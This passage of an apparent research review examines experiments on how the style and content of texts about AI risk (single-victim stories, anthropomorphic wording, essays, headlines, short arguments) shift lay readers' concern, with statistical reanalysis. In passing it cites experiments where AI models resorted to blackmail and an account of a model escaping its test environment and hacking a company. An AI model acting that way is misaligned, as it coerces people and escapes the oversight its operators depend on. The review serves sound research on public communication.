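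For AI risk, the outcome might depend on how settled people's opinions are. Heavy news coverage in 2026 makes opinions about AI risk more like those about science funding than those about satellites. But many people who have heard the warnings have never considered the argument behind them, and they may have as much to learn from a good scenario as the participants did about card payments.

The participants' comments also show that vivid detail can make a story less believable. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme both in comments on what worked and in comments on what didn't. It helped some people imagine the problem, but others thought that no one with a serious illness would wait so long. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Readers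 are likely to react this way more often to scenarios that end in human extinction. Even so, attitudes changed more in the satellite experiment than in the science experiment.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured attitudes only right after the task, so the changes may not have lasted. Because they tested the system as a whole, they can't separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of writing. They also warn that someone could use such a system to make an invented danger feel real.

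### Respect without agreement

Some stories make readers respect the people in them without changing the readers' views. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, used a language model to turn comments from an American school district into first-person stories about a plan to redraw school zones. In an online experiment, they analysed the responses of 198 parents from elsewhere in the country. One group read stories based mainly on experiences, another read stories based mainly on opinions, a third read stories that mixed the two, and a fourth read lightly edited comments.

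Parents who read about experiences respected the views they read about more than parents who read opinions did (3.72 and 3.29 on a five-point scale), and trusted the people who held those views more (3.64 and 3.26). The groups didn't differ in how far they changed their own positions on the issue.

This is weak evidence that such stories can't change positions. With about 50 parents in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half a standard deviation. The stories may also have cancelled each other out, because every parent read two in favour of new boundaries and two against, whereas an author who warns about AI presents mainly one side.

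Overney and colleagues also interviewed 21 people from the district, and some of those with strong views accepted the events in a story but rejected its conclusion. One agreed that the problems were real but denied that new boundaries would solve them. Readers of a parable can likewise agree that the sparrows should have learned to tame owls first and still think that AI companies are doing something different.

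## Experiments that changed the style of a text about AI

A few researchers have tested the effects of style in texts about AI itself. They kept the subject the same but either presented a harm through one person instead of statistics or described machines in human terms. Their results are the most direct evidence available on the effects of style, although none of the texts they rewrote argued that AI poses an existential risk.

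### One victim or many

People often respond more strongly to one identified person in danger than to a much larger number they know only as a statistic. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, and charities use it when they put a single child on a poster. Adding even a second victim can weaken sympathy.

Tabi Ward led a study of this effect for her honours thesis, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (Ward and colleagues, 2024). The study used short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep features such as length and tone consistent.

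In all, 1,794 people from the US, UK and Australia each read one story and rated their concern before and after. Concern rose whichever story they read, but part of that rise could be a demand effect, since there was no group that didn't read a story. The comparison between versions is less vulnerable to this problem. Concern afterwards was 0.06 points higher among people who read about a single victim (p = 0.016).

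Ward and colleagues don't say how long the rating scale was, so 0.06 points means little by itself. The p-value gives a better idea of the size, because it corresponds to an effect 2.41 times its standard error. If half the participants read each version, the standardised effect is

d ≈ 2.41 × √(2/897) ≈ 0.11

The effect would be even smaller if the analysis adjusted for people's first answers. It is therefore about as small as the advantage of stories over plain messages in the meta-analyses on other subjects.

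Readers found the stories about single victims more vivid, and in the researchers' model vividness accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. How controllable the risk felt accounts for almost none of the effect. Ward and colleagues conclude that vividness explains the whole effect, because the remaining 0.02 points are not statistically significant. But the standard error of that remainder is 0.03, so it could easily be as large as the total. People who already feared deepfakes may also have found it easier to picture the victim, in which case concern made the story vivid rather than the reverse. One caption in the post describes the stories about single victims as less vivid, which is probably a mistake, because the model would then imply that vividness lowers concern.

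### Victims of a risk to everyone

Writers can name people whom facial recognition has harmed, but extinction has no victims yet, a difficulty that Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Their most compelling story was nevertheless a hypothetical one about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, while the other stories came from news reports. An imagined victim can evidently hold readers' attention, though the story may have done well because nerve agents are more frightening than most of the other subjects.

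A writer could follow one person through the end of the world in the same way. Readers might worry more after seeing what happens to her, but her fate gives them no new reason to think an AI could take control. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* doubted that the result applies to existential risk, because very specific stories on that subject had seemed to backfire. The commenter gave no data, but some participants in the satellite experiment did find their stories too extreme to believe.

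A text can also make the reader the victim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that stories of extinction lack "self-referential anchors", or links to the reader's own life. The writing system that Ashkinaze and colleagues built supplies such links. In their satellite experiment, 23 percent of the useful comments on what worked were about rehearsing what the participant would do in an attack. A story in which everyone dies gives readers much less to rehearse than one about a day without card payments.

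One explanation of the identifiable-victim effect is that people respond to the share of a group that is in danger. A single victim is the whole group, whereas a thousand people with a disease are a tiny share of a country. If this explanation is right, a danger to all of humanity should move people without any individual victim, because it also threatens the whole group. Ward and colleagues couldn't test this idea with harms that threaten only some people.

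Their advice to writers also goes beyond their results. They suggest that a well-known example, in which someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, would raise less concern than the idea of billions of AIs earning money to rent more hardware. Neither passage has a victim, and neither was among the stories they tested. The strawberry example is also meant to explain the technical problem of specifying a task safely, so how much concern it raises is the wrong measure of whether it works.

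### Describing machines in human terms

Writers on AI risk often say that a system wants, knows or decides something. Critics think this anthropomorphic language leads people to overestimate what the systems can do and to trust them too much.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects trust. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two tutoring apps, and described each product in human terms and again without them, in fewer than 80 words each time. Across two rounds, 954 participants saw one product from a pair described in human terms and the other described without them. When asked which they would trust for their own use, participants picked the product described in human terms in 51.0 percent of 4,985 choices. Given the sample size, a true share above about 53 percent is unlikely.

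Human terms did attract people to the recommendation systems and personal assistants. The researchers used a different kind of human term for these products in each round, so the type of product probably mattered more than the particular words. A forced choice is also a poor measure of trust. Many participants said they distrusted both products and picked the one that would do less damage if it failed.

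Hou and colleagues asked about matters closer to AI risk, including whether people could lose control of AI. They made packets of seven or eight pages from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, chosen for their neutral stance. Some edits replaced a verb, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. Others described the system as a tool, so that companies use a recommendation system to make predictions instead of the system making them. The 815 people in the final sample, all in the US and without a background in computer science, took part between January and May 2026.

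With the two subjects pooled, the results favoured no effect of human terms on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the other, which was whether AI would become as good as human teachers. Readers may already think of AI in human terms, so that changing the verbs in a few pages adds little. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected metaphors for AI from about 12,000 Americans and found that they became markedly more human-like between 2023 and 2024.

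### Reading the Bayes factors

An ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect, but the Bayes factors that Hou and colleagues used can provide evidence that there is none:

BF = probability of the data if there is no effect / probability of the data if there is one

For opinions on whether AI is good or bad for society, the pooled Bayes factor was 8.2, meaning the answers were about eight times as probable if human terms made no difference as if they did. Hou and colleagues treat a factor above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and one above 10 as strong evidence. They treat a factor below 1/3 as evidence for an effect, and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

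The result depends on how large the researchers expect any effect to be. For five-point scales, Hou and colleagues assumed that any effect would come from a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point. A true effect of 0.05 points is much closer to zero than to a typical value from that distribution, so it would usually count as evidence for no effect. When they halved the standard deviation, the Bayes factor for the language-model packets on the same question fell from 6.6 to 3.4, which is still moderate evidence, but barely.

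The published figures imply that the pooled comparison for this question has a standard error of about 0.05 points. An effect much larger than 0.1 points is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

### The packet of warnings

Another 100 people read warnings about AI, and 97 of them passed the comprehension test. Their packet contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included this packet to check that a single session could change people's views at all.

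Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers before and after this packet, without a control group. But they assigned people to all five packets at random, so readers of the neutral packets can serve as the control group. The table compares the two groups using their published average answers, in points on five-point scales.

| Outcome | Change after warnings | Average change after neutral packets | Difference |
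|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| People could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The control group strengthens the result on safety testing. Its members read the neutral packets, answered the same new questions in the second survey, and became more confident, so the change of questions probably hid part of the effect rather than causing it.

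Comparison with the neutral groups matters even more for the result on loss of control. Hou and colleagues found this result inconclusive, and agreement fell slightly among people who read the warnings. But the statements they judged after reading were more extreme than those before. They were first asked whether humans might rely too much on AI, and later whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Agreement also fell in all four neutral groups, by much more on average. Compared with those groups, people who read the warnings ended up about 0.4 points more inclined to think that humans could lose control. If answers varied about equally in every group, that gap is more than four standard errors.

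The gap is only about 0.2 points when the comparison includes just the neutral packets on language models. Agreement fell by 0.35 points among readers of those packets and by 0.72 among people who had read about recommendation systems. The choice of subject therefore made a difference of almost 0.4 points, while the pooled effect of human terms on the same outcome was about 0.03. One article in the language-model packets explained that nobody fully understands how these models work, which is a reason to worry about control even in a neutral text.

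The comparison shows that a text can change beliefs about loss of control within an hour, but not which kind of prose works best, because the warnings differed from the neutral packets in subject, tone and authorship. Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that people used more human terms in their own writing after reading the warnings, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

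### Reading level and the people left out

Hou and colleagues tried to keep both versions of each article equally readable, but the edits seem to have made some passages harder to read. They print one short passage from each pair of packets. The passage on language models has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of about 15.9 with human terms and 17.3 without them. The passage on recommendation systems has a level of about 13.6 with them and 16.5 without. Most of the increase in the second passage comes from longer sentences, because describing a machine as a tool means mentioning who uses it.

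The comprehension test provides weak evidence in the same direction. More people failed it after reading a description of language models that avoided human terms than after reading one that used them, a difference that would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Failure rates for the two recommendation packets were almost the same, even though their printed passages differ more in grade level.

Excluding people who failed is reasonable in a study of anthropomorphism, where the researchers want to know that everyone took in the wording, but it would undermine a study of reading level. Suppose that 80 of 100 readers understand a hard text and 90 of 100 understand an easy one, and that everyone who understands becomes more concerned while the others don't. An analysis of only the people who passed would show the same change in both groups, so the result would not reflect the 10 extra people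 whom the easy text made more concerned.

### Why the results differ

Ward and colleagues found a small effect of style, while the studies of anthropomorphic language found none overall. Sample size could explain much of this difference. With 718 people in its main comparison, the experiment by Hou and colleagues had only about a 30 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an effect as large as the 0.11 standard deviations that Ward and colleagues found for a single victim.

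The two studies also changed different things. A story about one person includes events and consequences that a set of statistics leaves out, so the two differ in content as well as style. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" changes much less. Ward and colleagues also measured concern about AI risks right after people read a story about such a risk, while Hou and colleagues used neutral explanatory articles and then asked about jobs, blame and safety testing, which many of the articles had little to do with. Human terms might matter more in a text that argues that AI is risky, where the claim that a system wants something is part of the argument.

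### The missing test

A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that varied only the reading level of a text about AI risk. An earlier search found no experiment that compared a parable with a plain statement of the same argument.

Some studies come close to testing the effect of style alone. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment. The texts differed in argument as well as style, and the readers were experts rather than lay people. The experiments in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* changed which risks people read about, not how the text described them.

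## Experiments that compared whole texts or arguments about AI risk

Several experiments have compared complete texts or arguments about AI risk. These differ in style, length and content all at once, as do the articles people send to warn their friends about AI. The experiments can't isolate the effect of style, but they show how much the choice of text matters in total. Style is unlikely to matter more than that, unless differences in content or length offset its effect.

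### Four essays and an unrelated one

In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander ran an experiment on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to find out which essay on AI risk was best at convincing newcomers. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he describes asking about 3,000 people to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI is risky. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo.

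Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays, and 67 percent of readers had no idea who had written theirs. About 70 percent finished their essay, and another 22 percent read at least half. His main question, chosen in advance, was how concerned readers were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. To limit demand effects, he asked only half of them this question before they read. That half's answers changed in the same way as everyone else's.

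Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. Readers of the four essays on AI risk were significantly more concerned afterward than readers of Carroll's essay, but concern didn't differ significantly among the four. A commenter, PedroS, used Alexander's published data to count how many people each essay had persuaded.

| Essay | Style | More convinced | No change | Less convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
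| *The AI Revolution*, from the website Wait But Why | Popular explainer with jokes and graphs | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Alexander's draft *Superintelligence FAQ* | Questions and answers | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| Lyle Cantor's *Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI* | Dry and academic | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| Michael Cohen's *Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* | Not very sober, in one reader's opinion | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
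| Carroll's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* | Unrelated to AI risk | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because PedroS doesn't say which answers he counted. If he counted only people who had answered before reading, there were about 360 for each essay. With groups of that size, the highest and lowest of four equally persuasive essays would typically differ by about 5 points by chance alone. The actual gap was 2.4 points, so it isn't evidence that any of the four was more persuasive than the others.

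Sixty-three percent of people who read the essays on AI risk became more convinced, as did half of those who read a placebo text about simulations. The difference is only about 13 points, so without the placebo group Alexander might have overestimated the essays' effect.

### What the dry essay shows

Cantor's essay is the experiment's closest thing to a test of difficult prose. One commenter picked out a sentence about how the researcher Steve Omohundro applies a theory of microeconomics to AI, and asked how anyone outside the field could be expected to understand it. That sentence has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of about 25. Another reader called the essay long, wordy and dry, and a third gave up in the second paragraph.

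Even so, it persuaded about as many people on the day as the other essays did. Cantor pointed out that it was about a fifth of their length, so readers who complained that it was long must have meant that it felt long. Perhaps its dry prose didn't make it less persuasive, or perhaps its brevity or respectable tone made up for the prose. Cantor says he chose the tone so that readers wouldn't think he was crazy.

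The essay wasn't purely abstract either, because it included the parable of the paperclip maximiser. After the parable, Cantor raised an objection on readers' behalf, that a clever machine would surely see that paperclips are a stupid goal. He later said he had expected most readers to think this. One reader was offended and stopped there, because she had never supposed that an AI would think like a person. Raising the objection may well help people new to the subject, but this reader had grown up on science fiction.

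When Alexander surveyed participants again a month later, about two-thirds of the overall effect remained, and readers of all four essays were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. The effect of Cantor's essay lasted least well. Alexander attributed this to noise, which is reasonable because one of the four had to come last and he had no particular reason to expect it to be Cantor's. Another possible explanation is that people forget dry prose sooner. Only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey took the second, and those who disliked their essay may have been less likely to return.

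### Why such different essays had similar effects

Alexander also asked people how likely they found several steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 6.4 to 6.8 for a superintelligent AI turning hostile, and from 6.8 to 7.1 for a hostile AI defeating humanity. It also rose slightly for human-level AI arriving before 2100 (5.7 to 5.9) and for that AI becoming superintelligent within a year (4.8 to 5.2). People already thought it likely to become superintelligent within 30 years, and that rating stayed at 7.3.

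The essays emphasized different steps, but Alexander found little evidence that each had the most effect on the steps it emphasized. He suggests that people who became more worried in general may have raised their ratings for every step. A commenter concluded that the arguments didn't persuade anyone and that reading an essay simply brought AI risk to mind. If so, an essay's style hardly matters as long as people read it. But a reminder should wear off quickly, and most of this effect lasted a month.

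Few of the participants were lay readers in this report's sense. Only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate about AI risk, and 60 percent had at least a fairly good knowledge of it. Among the 38 percent with only a little knowledge, concern rose by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the overall rise of 0.5. All the participants read the blog of Alexander, who wrote one of the essays, and one commenter wondered whether the experiment would work for someone "less beloved". Their loyalty doesn't seem to have helped his essay, though, since its readers were somewhat less likely than other participants to become more concerned by 3 points or more.

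### Short arguments and the probabilities people give

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts tested much shorter texts on a less specialised audience. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", read one argument, and then estimated it again. The researchers call the survey casual and say they didn't check it carefully for errors.

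In the main round, 20 percent of people (about 100) raised their estimate, 15 percent (about 75) lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. If the arguments had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6 times in 100. Before reading anything, people gave an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

One of the 11 arguments was a control. The researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising readers' estimates, but readers rated it the third most compelling. That rating may be reasonable, since the text could be a good argument about music. But it shows that a writer who asks test readers how compelling a text is may not learn whether it changed their minds. For example,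 one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

The researchers also ranked the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates. Arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control ranked highest, followed by arguments about AI as a rival to humanity, such as the one that treats it as a second intelligent species. But with only about 45 people per argument, the study could reliably detect a difference between two arguments only if it was at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than any plausible effect of style.

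The argument from expert opinion ranked last. It cited 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. A commenter noticed that most people had started with a higher number, so the argument gave them a reason to lower it. The result is weak evidence about appeals to authority in general, but it does show that a warning can reassure people who expected something worse.

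### Counterarguments and answer formats

AI Impacts got a very different result when it listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen only about once in 80 times. The researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, and estimates then went up on average. This change in direction is hard to dismiss, although different people took part in different rounds and they weren't randomly assigned.

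This evidence is relevant to the dispute between campaigners who want to warn the public without hedging and those who prefer a cautious tone. A text that presents objections may persuade fewer people, though the objections may give them good reason to be less persuaded. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each objection, which might cancel the objection's effect and would give readers more information.

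The same result complicates any comparison between a parable and an explanatory article. Parables seldom list objections, while careful articles often do. If the parable raised belief more, the reason might be the missing objections rather than the story. An experimenter would have to include the same objections in both texts or omit them from both.

People's answers also depended on whether they typed a number into a box, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range. Those who used buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. The researchers suspect that buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used the slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice.

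To calculate averages from the buttons, AI Impacts treated each range as a single number, roughly its geometric mean. That is √(1 × 5) ≈ 2.2 percent for the 1 to 5 percent range and √(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2 percent for the 5 to 25 percent range. A reader whose estimate rises from 4.9 to 5.1 percent therefore counts as having moved by about 9 points, while one whose estimate rises from 6 to 24 percent counts as not having moved. The average change of 1.3 points is small enough for a few such cases to affect it.

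### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments from the University of Zurich, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Britons and Americans in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Participants in the other groups saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about either catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI.

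The table compares people who read about catastrophe with the control group. It shows the p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the dozens of hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
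| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, and they found no consistent sign that it does. The only result that suggested distraction, the drop of 0.42, didn't recur in the third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as evidence about individuals but notes that such talk could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

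A few lines of text were enough to make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, which is not quite the same as believing that one will happen. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and Hoes and Gilardi suspected that it mixed up likelihood and impact. They added a separate question about how likely each outcome was within ten years, but they report no figure for how the catastrophe headlines affected the answers on catastrophe. The size of the effect on capability ratings also depended on the scale. In the third experiment, it was about 6 percent of the full range on the five-point scale but only 3 percent on the ten-point scale.

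The experiments were designed to hold style constant, so they don't show how it affects readers' beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content. A researcher could use the same method to test style, by having a language model write one warning at several reading levels, or with and without a parable, and then checking that each version still made the same claims.

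### Is extinction the wrong subject or just too abstract?

The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues also compared themes, though of these studies it is the one campaigners are most likely to take as advice on style. It was meant to find which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four short messages, drawn at random from a set of 18 with three on each of six themes, and people chose the ones they found most and least compelling. Messages on jobs and children did best, and those on existential risk did worst. Inequality and mental health also did poorly, while weapons of mass destruction fell in the middle.

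Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. But in their detailed results, it was the weakest or second-weakest theme for most groups and ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, so the test measured them precisely, but three messages are too few to represent a theme. For example, one message on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", scored so badly that it pulled the whole theme down. Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Different wording might have changed the score for existential risk just as much. Trippenbach and colleagues also conclude, from the messages on jobs and children, that stating a risk works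 better than telling a vivid but detached story. With only three messages on each theme, they had very few examples of either approach to compare.

Because people had to pick a worst message every time, a message could come last even if it moved them. The test had no control group and didn't ask what people believed. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study from the same month that gives a different impression of how far apart people's worries are, because people rated 16 concerns about AI separately. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were rated highest, and the rest were close together. Clearer Thinking, which ran the study, says superintelligence was among the 16. The message test's researchers also have reason to doubt the winning message, because people in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own as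 a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly partly because people are reluctant to think about death. If that were the main reason, weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly. They also report that online searches about AI regulation rose after news coverage of a teenager's suicide, which suggests that the subject of death doesn't always put people off. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

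Their other explanation is that jobs and children are concrete while extinction is abstract. A test could vary a message's theme and its concreteness separately, with messages like these.

| | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs** | AI may disrupt the labour market. | Your employer could replace your whole team with AI next year. |
| **Loss of control** | Advanced AI poses an existential risk. | An AI broke out of its test and hacked another company. A more capable one might be impossible to stop. |

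If both concrete messages worked better than both abstract ones, writers could keep writing about extinction but describe it more concretely. If both messages about jobs worked better than the other two, concrete wording wouldn't be enough.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some support to the idea that concreteness matters. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. In July 2026, the consultancy's focus groups heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard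 of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible.

Both rounds were about extinction, so the theme can work in some forms. But Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other things between rounds. For example, the August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. More importantly, the Hugging Face incident is evidence as well as a concrete example. Someone who learns that an AI has escaped a test has a better reason to worry than someone who only imagines it, so an invented story in equally simple words might not have worked.

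Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this distinction when they discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. They credit it with changing public opinion, even though it was about a danger to civilization, and explain that audiences already knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The film gave a vivid picture of a possible future that audiences already found believable because of those bombings.

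*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* tested four texts on AI experts: Aschenbrenner's scenario, Russell's summary, a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them, including the vivid ones, clearly changed the experts' views. The experts rated Russell's sober summary as the most convincing, and some complained in their comments about dramatic storytelling or about predictions that just extended a line on a graph. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have missed any effect that wasn't very large. It also can't show how lay readers would react, since most of them couldn't spot a weak extrapolation as easily.

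### How much the choice of text matters

The experiments on lay and general audiences used different questions and scales. Expressing each average change as a share of the distance between the ends of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Experiment | What people read | What they rated | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | One essay | Concern, 1 to 10 | 0.5 | 5.6% |
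| Hoes and Gilardi, first | Five headlines with lead texts | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1 to 5 | 0.28 | 7.0% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third | Five headlines with lead texts | The same, 1 to 5 | 0.25 | 6.3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third | Five headlines with lead texts | The same, 1 to 10 | 0.31 | 3.4% |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | Probability, 0 to 100% | 1.3 | 1.3% |

Five headlines changed people's answers about as much as a long essay did. The two results may not be strictly comparable, because the essay readers already knew more about the subject, and one result is about concern and the other about capability. But the similarity fits the suspicion that much of the immediate effect comes from bringing the risk to mind. The effect on probability estimates was much smaller, so it may be harder to raise readers' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe than to make them more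 worried.

In Alexander's experiment, people read either an unrelated essay or one of four essays that argued for the same conclusion about AI risk. The share who became more convinced was about 13 percentage points higher among those who read an essay on AI risk. The most and least successful of the four essays differed by only 2 or 3 points, which is no more than chance would produce. Larger differences appeared when researchers changed what a text said, as AI Impacts did by adding counterarguments. Likewise, in the experiment by Hou and colleagues, warnings about AI had a clear effect compared with neutral articles, but describing machines in human terms had almost none.

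None of the experiments was large enough to detect a modest effect of style, so their results don't prove that style is unimportant. Suppose that plainer prose makes an essay a fifth more effective, so that it raises concern by 0.6 points instead of 0.5. If concern has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 0.1-point difference is an effect of d = 0.04, and detecting it would take about 9,800 readers for each version. The largest groups in any of these experiments had about 1,200.

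Some surveys without a control group suggest much bigger differences. *Paper Summary* reports that the share of American and Dutch adults who became more aware of the risk ranged from 26 to 64 percent, depending on the article or video. But each survey had only 50 participants, and in Alexander's experiment half the readers became more convinced after reading an essay unrelated to AI risk.

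## Surveys before and after a talk, article or video

People who give talks or publish articles about AI risk often check the effect by asking the audience the same question before and after. Without a control group, this kind of survey can show that answers changed, but not how much they would have changed anyway. It also cannot show which feature of the message mattered, because the audience gets the speaker, the arguments and the examples together.

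### News articles and videos

Alexia Georgiadis ran the ten surveys in *Paper Summary* for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of existential risks. Each of the 500 participants read an article or watched a video. These included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a 500-word explainer from Vox and articles from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

Georgiadis used two measures. First, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, from most to least likely. She counted participants as more aware if AI joined their list or moved up it afterwards, and on average 40 percent met this standard. Second, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

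The first measure is weak evidence of a change in belief. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked the question again. The measure also counts gains without subtracting losses, so if people answered carelessly and their lists changed at random, some would still count as more aware. The average probability doesn't have this second problem. It rose by 6.8 percentage points, about five times the rise AI Impacts found with short arguments, perhaps because the material was longer or the subject was newer to people. When the Existential Risk Observatory first asked Americans for three likely causes of extinction, in December 2022, 7 percent named AI or something similar, compared with 34 percent in its latest survey, in 2026.

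Videos raised the average probability by 4.8 points more than articles did. That could be an effect of the medium, but the videos also featured famous people, and one of the *Trouw* articles was about the Dutch government's digital agenda. Women's estimates rose by 4.3 points more than men's, and those of people with a bachelor's degree rose by 3.0 points more than other people's. The "other people" presumably included those with higher degrees, so this doesn't show that the effect grows with education, though the articles might have been too hard for less educated readers.

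The follow-up in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* tested seven more items on 350 Americans in April 2023, including a video and an article from Fox News. The video raised the average probability estimate by about 8 points and the article by about 4, but the article raised concern slightly more (0.9 points versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10).

Two articles from *Time* differed more. One by Yudkowsky raised the average probability by 11 points, and one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. This is weak evidence that Yudkowsky's blunt style made the difference, because each article had only 50 readers. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the gap would be 20 × √(2/50) = 4 points, so a gap of 7 could be due to chance. Both articles raised concern by the same amount, 1.3 points.

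The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trust in the outlet matters, because awareness rose least after the Fox News items and fewer people trusted Fox News. Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more, although one from the *Washington Post* raised it much less than a *Salon* article of similar length. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Paper Summary* had asked for this comparison to separate the effect of length from that of style. The comparison can't fully separate them, since longer articles may also contain more evidence. Another commenter warned that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and educated.

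### Asking people whether they changed

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot study that surveyed people only after they had read about AI risk. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts, then asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulating the industry. The whole task took them about three minutes. Seventy-nine said they were more concerned, 19 reported no change and 2 said they were less concerned.

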